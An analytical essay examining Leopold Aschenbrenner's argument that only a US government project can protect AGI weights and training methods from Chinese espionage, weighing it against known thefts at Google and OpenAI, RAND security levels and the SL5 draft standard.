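# Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that only a government project can secure AGI

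## What Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of its researchers, in the spring of 2024. He later founded a hedge fund, which held $1.5 billion by the time Sharon Goldman profiled him in *Fortune* in 2025. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by about 2027 and superintelligence by 2030. AGI means AI that can do the intellectual work of a skilled human across most fields, and superintelligence means AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. In two chapters, "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Project", he argues that AI companies cannot protect their work from states such as China, and that the US government will have to take charge of it.

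A spy in an AI company could steal two valuable things, the model weights and the algorithmic secrets. The weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. The algorithmic secrets are the company's unpublished methods for training better models or for training them with less computing power.

Aschenbrenner thought the labs' methods needed protection sooner than their model weights. In 2024, he wrote, a stolen copy of GPT-4 would have done China little good without the methods used to make it. But the labs were already working out the techniques that would lead to AGI, such as reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and those would stay useful in every later training run. Weights would become critical later, above all once a model could do AI research by itself. He worried most that China would steal such a model just before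 an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. China could then use the stolen copy to start its own explosion, however far behind it had been.

### The argument in six steps

1. AGI, and the superintelligence that follows it, will decide military power. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could settle a conflict, and that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s.
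2. A rival can get AGI by theft. Copying the weights gives it the finished system, and learning the methods lets it train its own.
3. The companies guard both about as well as a startup guards its software. Thousands of people across the labs can see the most important secrets, he writes, with almost no background checks or barriers between teams. Google DeepMind, which he considers perhaps the most secure lab, placed itself at level 0 on a scale that runs to 4. On his reading a lab needs level 3 to keep out a state like North Korea.
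4. Once China's leaders grasp what AGI means, they will make stealing it the top priority of their intelligence services. He pictures billions of dollars, thousands of staff and, at the extreme, special forces.
5. No company can hold out against an effort of that size. Companies lack expertise in state attacks, and they cannot threaten a leaker with prison.
6. So the state must lead.

Step 3 describes the labs of 2024, and outsiders can check at least part of it. Steps 4 and 5 are forecasts, and the conclusion depends on them, because Aschenbrenner concedes that private companies could probably resist normal economic espionage if they adopted the practices of a secretive hedge fund. Several people had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would wipe out their trading firm's advantage, yet such firms keep their secrets. He also doubted that China had recognized the importance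 of AGI by 2024. American security therefore only had to stay ahead of Chinese espionage as it grew, and the companies would need the state once they could no longer resist the spying on their own.

His evidence for step 5 is mostly a list of past attacks by states and lesser attackers. They have broken into iPhones using only a phone number, altered Google's source code and taken Microsoft executives' emails. They have also breached an airgapped atomic weapons programme (one physically disconnected from outside networks) and taken 22 million security clearance files from the US government. The last two attacks succeeded against governments, so although the list is good evidence that state attackers are formidable, it is no evidence that a government would stop them where a company could not. Aschenbrenner admits that the government's record is imperfect, and bases step 6 on its legal powers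 and expertise.

Another way to avoid step 5 is to stop advancing the frontier. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, starts from nearly the same premises and concludes that America should not let its labs go further until they are secure against states. Aschenbrenner recognised this option, writing that if security came too late, the US would have to either press ahead, in effect delivering superintelligence to China, or wait for the security work and perhaps lose its lead. He wanted a crash programme early enough to avoid that choice. The two writers disagree less about security than about how much of its lead America can safely give up for it.

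### What the methods are worth in computing power

Aschenbrenner measured leaked training methods in computing power to show that they matter more than people thought. He assumed that methods improve by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2 (10^0.5), so each year's methods get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power. Over two years, the improvement is a factor of 10. He expected American labs to be "years ahead" if they could keep their secrets, and valued that lead at 10 to 100 times the computing power, or two to four years of progress at his rate.

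He compares this with export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, which he guesses raise Chinese labs' computing costs about threefold. He argues that Washington was imposing heavy costs on American investors to gain a factor of 3 while the labs were letting a factor of 10 or more leak.

Aschenbrenner's rate of algorithmic progress may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth about 36 times (6 × 6) the computing power.

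| Length of the lead | At Aschenbrenner's rate (about 3.2x a year) | At Ho and colleagues' rate (6x a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8x | 2.4x |
| 1 year | 3.2x | 6x |
| 2 years | 10x | 36x |
| 4 years | 100x | about 1,300x |

The length of the lead matters at least as much as the rate. Secrets outweigh the threefold effect of the chip controls only when the lead is longer than about 11 months at Aschenbrenner's rate, or about 7 months at the sixfold rate. With a lead of half a year, the chip controls have the larger effect at either rate.

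This is the weak spot in the calculation, because his reason for expecting the gap to widen has not held up. The leading labs had stopped publishing, so he expected models that anyone can download to fall well behind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*, which grades his main predictions against the evidence of mid-2026, counts his prediction that open models would fade as his clearest miss. Where engineers can learn good methods from open models and published work, a thief gains only what those sources lack.

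Aschenbrenner thought that AI developers were about to hit a "data wall", the point at which they run short of text to train on and more computing power no longer gives a better model. The value of a method for getting past the wall could not be measured in chips, because no number of chips could replace it. If American labs found such a method and China neither copied nor rediscovered it, the American advantage would be larger than any in the table.

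### How much he claims for the government

The two chapters contain at least three versions of the conclusion, and they are easy to run together.

Aschenbrenner's mildest claim is that real security "will only be possible with government help". Help could mean much less than control. Intelligence agencies could vet staff, test defences and share warnings while the companies kept running their own research.

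Aschenbrenner attributes a stronger version of the claim to an unnamed "high-level security expert", who thought that even with an all-out private security effort, China would probably still get the AGI weights if it made them its first priority. In the expert's view, only "more or less, a government project" would bring the chance of theft below 10%. This is the only probability Aschenbrenner gives for the claim, and it is thin support because readers cannot tell who the expert is or how they reached the figure. The estimate also covers only weights, although Aschenbrenner calls the methods arguably the more urgent problem. The conclusion depends heavily on the threshold, since someone willing to accept a 20% risk of theft might settle for much less than a government project.

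Aschenbrenner makes his strongest claim in "The Project": "In some sense, security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". But a few lines earlier he says it is "probably impossible" for a private company to get good enough security against the full force of Chinese espionage, and that the task will take "extensive cooperation" from US intelligence agencies. Extensive cooperation is much less than a government project, unless "project" is defined broadly enough to include it.

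"The Project" is Aschenbrenner's name for the government-led AGI effort he expects, which he says need not be nationalisation. The relationship might resemble the one between the Defense Department and Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons under contract. Cloud companies, AI labs and the government might also form a joint venture, with the labs agreeing more or less "voluntarily" to merge. In a footnote he calls his main version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction, because the firms that make parts for nuclear weapons may never possess a finished one.

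Aschenbrenner is firmer on other details. He writes that the government will be "at the helm", Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure location and work in a SCIF (Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a secured room or building for classified material). A defence contract with tighter security would fit the loose description but lack most of these features. Whether The Project has begun therefore depends on which description is used.

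The security argument also supports a narrower role for the state than Aschenbrenner wants. A government could guard a private lab's buildings, vet its staff and watch its networks without deciding what the lab trains or how anyone uses it. To justify government command, he needs a separate argument about who should hold so much power. He argues that superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon and that no chief executive should control it alone, because one who did might be able to overthrow the US government. He adds that courts, elections and the military's norm of refusing illegal orders have restrained state power for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested", apparently a reference to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. This argument is independent of the security one, since it would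 apply even to a lab that no spy could enter, and someone could reject it while accepting everything he says about spies.

Aschenbrenner describes his main claim, that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it, as "not normative, but descriptive". But the chapter also recommends a government project. One heading reads "Why The Project is the only way", and he calls The Project the only sane option available. The prediction could come true even if the recommendation is wrong. He partly concedes this, since he is not confident that a government project would be competent and calls its competence perhaps the most important open question.

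### His replies to two objections

Some people in the industry held that strict security would slow American research too much. Aschenbrenner answers that America would keep an edge if it moved at 90% of full speed and protected its secrets, but would have none if it moved at full speed and everything was stolen. No lab tightens security alone because each fears that slowing by a tenth would cost it ground to less careful competitors, although the country would gain if they all did it. He adds that the government will eventually impose a security crackdown, and that labs will suffer more if they have to start from nothing.

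His reply is sound for the numbers he picks. If security worked perfectly, a 10% slowdown would be worthwhile as long as it kept more than a tenth of the American lead from leaking. But the measures he lists go well beyond ordinary good practice, and include putting researchers in secure rooms, sealing teams off from one another and having several people approve every run of code. If these measures halved the pace of research, the tradeoff would be much harder to justify, because China also makes progress of its own and a slow enough American lab would lose its lead without any theft.

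A shared reluctance to go first is also a common reason to regulate. A binding security standard would put the same burden on every lab and leave them all private. Aschenbrenner considers regulation when he discusses safety, and thinks it might be enough if AI developed slowly. But he expects an intelligence explosion to be more like a war, with decisions due every week on ambiguous evidence, and he does not believe regulation could keep up.

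The other objection is that America would stay ahead even if its secrets leaked, by moving faster in other ways. Aschenbrenner thinks that China might "brutely outbuild" the United States in data centres and power supply, and might proceed with less caution, so it could win with models that were only as good as America's. He also thinks the size of the lead matters, because a lead of one or two years would leave room for an extra six months of safety research at the critical moment, while a lead of one or two months would leave none. Russia, Iran and North Korea could also steal the same files. This concern holds whoever wins the race, but it applies far more to model weights than to methods, since a country without large computing clusters could do little with a training recipe.

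### The dates, and what he has said since

Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and The Project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. Outsiders can hardly check the forecast about leaks, since a spy service that succeeded would have every reason to keep quiet.

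Aschenbrenner's predictions about the technology have held up well. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, raised doubts in 2024 about AGI by 2027, but those doubts carry much less weight in late 2026. AI now does a large share of the work of building AI. According to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an article for the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology, AI agents at OpenAI put in about eight working days for every human working day, up from 0.7 in May 2025. The article also reports an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, and that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

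His political forecasts have been less accurate so far. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach points to the Gulf, where Aschenbrenner had warned against building AI clusters ("Would you do the Manhattan Project in the UAE?"). In November 2025 the US government authorised the export of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company HUMAIN. Dubach says Aschenbrenner expected this same government to nationalise the labs, which overstates the chapter's prediction. Still, a government preparing to gather every available chip at home would be unlikely to approve such exports.

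Aschenbrenner shortened his timetable in a letter to his fund's investors dated 24 November 2026. He now expects "full-on superintelligence" in 2028, as Dina (2026) reported in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, whereas the essays had said 2030. He also disclosed that the fund had lost 65% in a single quarter. A report on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), gives his intermediate dates. He expects Anthropic's Claude to fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, and an automated AI researcher better than any human to exist by the end of that year. He concedes in the letter that he assumed the curve behind the Claude dates rather than fitting it to data. Anthropic is his fund's largest private holding, so he also has a financial stake in the outcome.

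The letter also changes the compute comparison. According to 晓静, Aschenbrenner puts past progress in methods at about threefold a year, as he did in 2024, but says it is now two to three times as fast. In his original calculation, that would be 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year. A six-month lead would then be worth 3 to 6 times the computing power, which is at least as much as his figure for the chip controls and would restore much of the strength the argument lost because of open models. Stolen methods would also become outdated sooner, so a single theft would help China less and it would need a spy who stays in place.

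His new timeline makes his own plan for protecting model weights harder to carry out. In 2024 he wrote that the infrastructure to protect them would probably take many years to build, and he most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research by itself. He now expects a superhuman model of that kind about 13 months after the date of the letter.

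## His dismissal from OpenAI and the known thefts from AI companies

Aschenbrenner's claim that AI labs guarded their secrets the way startups do draws partly on what he saw at OpenAI. He worked there for about a year on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024, on the day he published his essays, he described his dismissal on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

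### The memo, the warning and the firing

By his account, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo in 2023 in which he called OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with a few colleagues and a couple of senior managers, who mostly told him it was helpful. A few weeks later, after what he calls a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Within days he learned that the company's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the board had pressed them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning, and he recalls someone from that department telling him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party. He concedes that he could have been more diplomatic.

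OpenAI fired him in April 2024. A lawyer first questioned him about his views on AGI, how much security it needed, whether the government should be involved, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. OpenAI then searched his digital records and found a document he had shared with three outside researchers the year before. He describes it as brainstorming notes on safety and security, says he had removed a reference to a future computing cluster before sharing it, and says staff often asked outsiders for such feedback. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. The company also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and of discussing policy with outsiders, including his view that AGI would become a government project. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him rather than just warning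 him because it had already warned him over the memo.

OpenAI denies that his concerns about security led to his dismissal. It did not reply when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024 for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the *New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with much of what he had since said about its work, including its security. Matt Knight, OpenAI's head of security, told the newspaper that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. OpenAI had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board.

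The two accounts disagree about why he was fired, and outsiders have no written warning or record of the meeting that could settle it. Zvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that nobody outside knew what Aschenbrenner's version left out. Aschenbrenner had reasons to tell it his way, since he was promoting the essays and launching an investment firm. But he also says he turned down nearly a million dollars in equity because OpenAI wanted a non-disclosure agreement in return, which suggests he cared about being free to speak.

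If everything he said is true, OpenAI's managers punished an employee for taking a security complaint to the board, and other employees would have learned to keep quiet. That would be a serious failing in a company that claims to be building AGI. But it would be one company's failing in 2023 and 2024, and a new chief executive, a stronger board or a whistleblower law might fix it. His testimony supports the third step of his argument, that the labs were careless, but is barely relevant to the fifth, that no company could resist a determined state even if it tried.

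### The breach of OpenAI's staff forum

Better evidence of weak security at OpenAI comes from people other than Aschenbrenner. In July 2024 the *New York Times* published a report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). Two people familiar with the incident said a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023. The hacker copied details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government and had taken no information about customers or partners.

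The public does not know what the "major security incident" in Aschenbrenner's story was. The *Times* reported that he had alluded to the forum breach on a podcast, suggesting that it was the incident he meant. But Bourgeois said that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told its board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. If so, it cannot have happened a few weeks after he wrote his memo there. A footnote to Patel's transcript also states that an item once linked at that point was not the incident Aschenbrenner meant, but it identifies neither the item nor the incident.

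The breach supports Aschenbrenner's view that the methods were more exposed than the weights. Engineers have to discuss their methods to do their work, so the secrets end up in chats and forums that a company may guard less closely than its main servers. If OpenAI's executives were right about the hacker, a single person was able to break in.

### Linwei Ding and Google's chip designs

The best-documented theft took place at Google, which Aschenbrenner thought probably had the best security of any AI lab. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, software engineer Linwei Ding took more than two thousand pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023. According to the indictment, which *Situational Awareness* quotes, he copied text from Google's source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes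 into PDF files, and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal account. The prosecutors wrote that this helped him "evade immediate detection", probably because a PDF of somebody's notes looks less suspicious than a source file.

Meanwhile Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of one Chinese company and was founding another, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

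Google had guards, cameras at most building entrances and badge-controlled doors, according to the Justice Department's *Indictment*. Ding got around the badge controls by asking a colleague to scan his badge on three days in December 2023 while Ding was in China, according to Law360's account of the indictment, *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say*. Google caught Ding because he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. The Wire China reports that Google's security staff received a tip about his activities there on 29 December. They then checked his laptop's logs and found that he had uploaded hundreds of files. Google found this evidence only after the tip, about 19 months after the first theft and eight months after the last upload.

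In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, which required proof that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had relied partly on his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and his plans to work with two state-controlled entities. The judge ruled that this evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stand, though Ding is appealing.

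Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried up to ten years. Aschenbrenner rightly lists the threat of prison among the powers that only a government has, but American prosecutors already use it on behalf of private companies. Classifying AI research would let them punish more kinds of disclosure, and perhaps more harshly, without requiring the government to run the research.

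The files Ding took described Google's custom AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. They would help someone build the machine that trains a model, but they contained no finished model, and the published descriptions of the stolen secrets do not mention new training methods. Those were the two assets Aschenbrenner most wanted to protect.

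Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. If a clumsy insider could take files for most of a year, a trained spy with help from an intelligence service could presumably have done better. But Google could have caught this insider with ordinary measures, such as an alert when an employee uploads hundreds of files to a personal account. The case strongly suggests that Google's security was poor in 2022 and 2023, but it does little to show that only a government could have improved it.

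### The recorder at OpenAI

In October 2026 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at OpenAI who had worked at Meta. It accused him of planting a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026). Prosecutors charged him with illegal interception, not espionage, and no court has yet decided whether he is guilty.

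The suspicion of a foreign connection comes from Alfozan's contact with the Saudi royal family. Prosecutors told the court that he was often in touch with an unnamed member of the family, and Judge Alex Tse ordered him held as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). AFP's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026) reports that Tse reversed his decision on 24 November and allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, of which Alfozan must pay half and three friends must guarantee the rest.

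Alfozan's lawyer argued that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. The prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to presume the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that the judge cited insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government. The bail decision does not settle whether he is guilty, and new evidence could still affect the case.

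If the accusation is true, the case shows a risk that protecting model weights would not remove. A recorder in a meeting room could pick up research plans, training methods and the company's view of its own weaknesses. Searching meeting rooms and banning personal electronics from them would help, and a private company can do both.

American prosecutors have not established that a state was involved in either Ding's or Alfozan's case. This matters less to Aschenbrenner's argument than it did in court, because a Chinese startup holding Google's designs could later hand them to the Chinese government, whatever the thief had intended. But his case for government control rests on the resources a state could use if it made theft its top priority, and neither man is known to have had such backing.

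### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This doesn't require getting inside the company or taking the model's weights. The rival writes a large set of questions, sends them to the stronger model through customer accounts, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. If the answers include the reasoning steps, the weaker model can also learn how to approach the problems.

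American AI companies accused Chinese developers of distilling their models in 2026. The White House accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

It is hard to stop, as an example with invented but plausible numbers illustrates. Suppose a developer wants a million answers of 2,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). At $10 per million tokens, the two billion tokens would cost $20,000. If the developer spread the questions over a thousand accounts, each account would send a thousand, which a busy customer might easily do.

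Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, which needs only the text that the company's servers send to customers. A company can check customers' identities, limit their use, hide the model's reasoning and close suspicious accounts. These measures make distillation harder, but only taking the model off the market ends it. A government project that sold access to its models would have the same problem.

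Distillation has limits. The copying developer must already have a capable model and the computing power to train it. It gets examples of what the stronger model can do, but has to work out for itself how the other company built that model. When a better model comes out, the developer has to collect new examples.

### Did the breakthroughs leak by mid-2026?

Aschenbrenner expected breakthroughs to leak by June 2026. Some of them were likely to come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

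He was right that reinforcement learning would matter, and Chinese developers did learn to use it well before his deadline. OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. But DeepSeek also published a paper explaining its method and let anyone download the weights. After that, Chinese labs had a working method they didn't need to steal, whether or not American secrets had helped DeepSeek develop it.

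So China obtained at least one of the methods Aschenbrenner had in mind, but theft is only one of several ways it could have done so.

| How a method or ability could reach China | Public evidence | Would tighter security at American labs stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | Ding's convictions and the 2023 OpenAI breach, neither tied to a state | Much of it |
| Hiring | Aschenbrenner's second-hand report of ByteDance's recruiting | Only if staff also lose some freedom to change jobs |
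| Published research | Open papers and downloadable models | No |
| Independent discovery | A large pool of Chinese researchers | No |
| Distillation | Accusations by American companies and the White House | No, as long as the models are on sale |

Aschenbrenner gave too little weight to independent discovery. According to the *Times* report, China was by some measures producing almost half of the world's top AI researchers. People with similar training who read the same papers often try the same ideas. After a product launch, every competitor also knows that some method works and is worth looking for.

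His own historical example depends on keeping that kind of hint from a rival. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that can control a nuclear reaction. A German physicist, Walther Bothe, later measured it incorrectly and had no published result to check against, so the German project turned to heavy water instead. Secrecy worked because the Germans did not know that graphite was suitable, whereas an AI company that sells a reasoning model has already shown its rivals that such models work.

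Hiring is harder to classify. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says friends told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed almost everyone listed on Google's Gemini paper to offer them a senior job. An engineer who accepts such an offer may bring knowledge of unpublished methods without copying any files. If that counts as a leak, his forecast was very likely to come true in some form, since thousands of people knew the secrets. But no public evidence supports the forecast if it means that Chinese intelligence obtained the key breakthroughs from American labs.

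Investigators could look for evidence that distinguishes the explanations. If a Chinese system was built with stolen work, it might contain another company's unpublished code, internal names or odd design choices. A lab that found a method by itself should have records of the failed experiments that came first. Distillation should produce gains soon after an American model goes on sale, and the Chinese model may sometimes make the same mistakes as the American one. The speed of Chinese progress alone cannot settle the question, because every explanation in the table predicts fast progress.

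### How much theft goes unseen

The public record up to early December 2026 contains no confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights. How reassuring that is depends on how often such thefts become public. If states had stolen weights five times, and each theft had a one in ten chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none of them would be 0.9^5, or about 59%. If each had an even chance, it would be 0.5^5, or about 3%. Nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate of how likely a theft is to become public, and a lab with poor security is also less likely to notice one.

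The known cases became public through luck or carelessness. Ding promoted his company in public. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year, until people who knew about it told a newspaper. A professional spy would avoid Ding's mistakes, so the known cases overrepresent amateurs. They set a minimum for the number of thefts but are little help in estimating the total.

Theft of a training method is harder to detect than theft of a model's weights. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, and moving it out of a network creates traffic that a careful company can watch for. A training method may be simple enough to explain in a short conversation. The lack of confirmed thefts is therefore somewhat better evidence that the weights are safe than that the methods are.

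The silence isn't proof of successful spying either. Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was already downloading all the American labs' research and code every night. Reports of distillation are some evidence that China's AI companies don't also have the weights, since a company with copies of the American models could question them on its own computers without paying for access or risking a ban. Chinese intelligence might have stolen the weights and kept them from these companies, but then the theft would have done little so far to help the companies catch up.

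## What state-proof security requires and how close companies are

Aschenbrenner refers readers to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, as the best public resource on what security against a state would require. The report supports his claim that the problem is hard more strongly than his claim that only a government project can solve it.

### RAND's five levels

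RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, such as exploiting old software bugs, bribing employees or staging a military takeover, and looked for real cases of each. Experts then scored how likely five classes of attacker were to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Each security level corresponds to one class of attacker and has a list of suggested protections.

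| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

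The layers have to be independent, so that breaking one doesn't help with the next. If an attacker has a 50% chance of beating each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and about 0.4% with eight. A state that could beat each layer 80% of the time would still get through all eight about 17% of the time (0.8^8), which is more than the 10% that Aschenbrenner's unnamed expert had in mind. Real layers are also less independent than this calculation assumes, since one bribed administrator may have access to several.

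RAND's researchers wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5, the top security level, "is currently not possible" and that realizing all SL5 measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community."

"Assistance" matches the mildest of Aschenbrenner's claims, that real security needs government help, but it falls well short of a government project. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the state a similarly limited role, saying that companies near the top of the scale may need advice and support from intelligence agencies. However, RAND's researchers set out to advise companies and left government action outside their scope, so their report's omission of a government project is not evidence against one.

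The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they were deeply divided about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Aschenbrenner's argument holds only if the US government could stop China's best effort and no company could. If the first group is right, companies can manage alone, and if the second is right, a government project would fail too.

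### A design for private labs

The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group, is trying to make SL5, the top security level, possible at private labs. It started in March 2025 as a project of the nonprofit Institute for Security and Technology. Two months later, its co-lead wrote in *Security* that the group had about 40 people and wanted American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years (Thiergart, 2025). By March 2026, its technical track alone had 100 members, and the group had published a first draft standard. OpenAI's head of security and Anthropic's deputy head of security contributed to the draft but may not endorse all of it.

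In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with about 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. They want labs to start on the buildings, chips and staff vetting that take years, so that by 2028 or 2029 a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They don't ask labs to operate at SL5 yet.

A lab that followed the draft would train and use its best models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in sealed parts of that network called Weight Enclaves, where only tested and digitally signed code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would slow a thief even if every other defence failed. People would work in windowless, shielded rooms built to SCIF standards, and nobody could be in them alone.

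Parts of this design do not exist yet. When Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still relied on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and chip makers did not promise that their chips would withstand physical attacks. Changing that takes years because engineers have to design the features into the silicon. Nobody has a reliable way to detect sabotage hidden in training data. The draft also leaves open whether private background checks can ever be good enough.

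Government standards are at an early stage too. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, based on input from 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres. In July 2026 NIST, the federal standards agency, held a workshop with sessions on the SL5 draft and a RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). It then released its own draft analysis and basic recommendations, which the law firm Wiley summarised in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

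The schedule is a problem even if the design works. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Aschenbrenner now expects a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, at least a year before a lab on the task force's later schedule would be ready. A government project would need the same chips and buildings, so it would face much of the same delay.

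### Who could carry out Aschenbrenner's list

The table uses RAND's report and the SL5 draft to sort the measures Aschenbrenner listed for state-proof security by who could carry them out.

| Measure | Who could do it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Airgapped data centres | Company alone | Sites may have to exchange large files on encrypted disks |
| Physical security like a military base's | Company with state help | A company can hire guards, but it takes a state to repel another state's special forces |
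| Equal protection for inference clusters, which run finished models | Company alone, for internal use | No proven way to do this while serving the public |
| Hardware encryption | Company alone, working with chip makers | Some features are missing from current chips |
| Supply-chain scrutiny | Company with state help | A company can inspect parts, but spy agencies may know more about which suppliers a rival has infiltrated |
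| Research in SCIFs | Company alone | It can build to the standard, but only the government can approve a room for classified work |
| Background checks and monitoring | Company with state help | Private investigators have less access to records |
| Security clearances, and prison for leaking classified information | State only | The research would have to be classified |
| Several people's approval to run code | Company alone | It slows research |
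| Testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) | State only | Private testers are a partial substitute |

Only two rows require the state's involvement, and neither requires the state to run the research. Employees of private defence contractors already hold clearances, and the NSA could test a private company's network. Government contractors can also use NSA-certified encryption equipment, which meets a higher standard than the commercial equipment in the SL5 draft. The think tank IFP wants the NSA to help with software security by improving and sharing methods for auditing code. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that lab security should be a national security responsibility and not a private business decision, but the labs it proposes to secure are still companies.

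Of the measures on the list, staff vetting best supports Aschenbrenner's argument. Thiergart and colleagues propose a private version of the government's clearance form, plus interviews with applicants and their referees for the most sensitive jobs. They concede that private vetting is "inherently limited" and that labs may need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new laws. If the government decides who may enter the building, it also has a large say in who does the research, even if a company pays the researchers.

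### Where the companies stand

In 2024, Google DeepMind gave itself a level 0, which corresponded to RAND's SL1. The company has since set higher targets. The April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could seriously help people carry out cyberattacks or build weapons of mass destruction. This is RAND's SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The framework recommends level 3 once a model has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 once a model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI.

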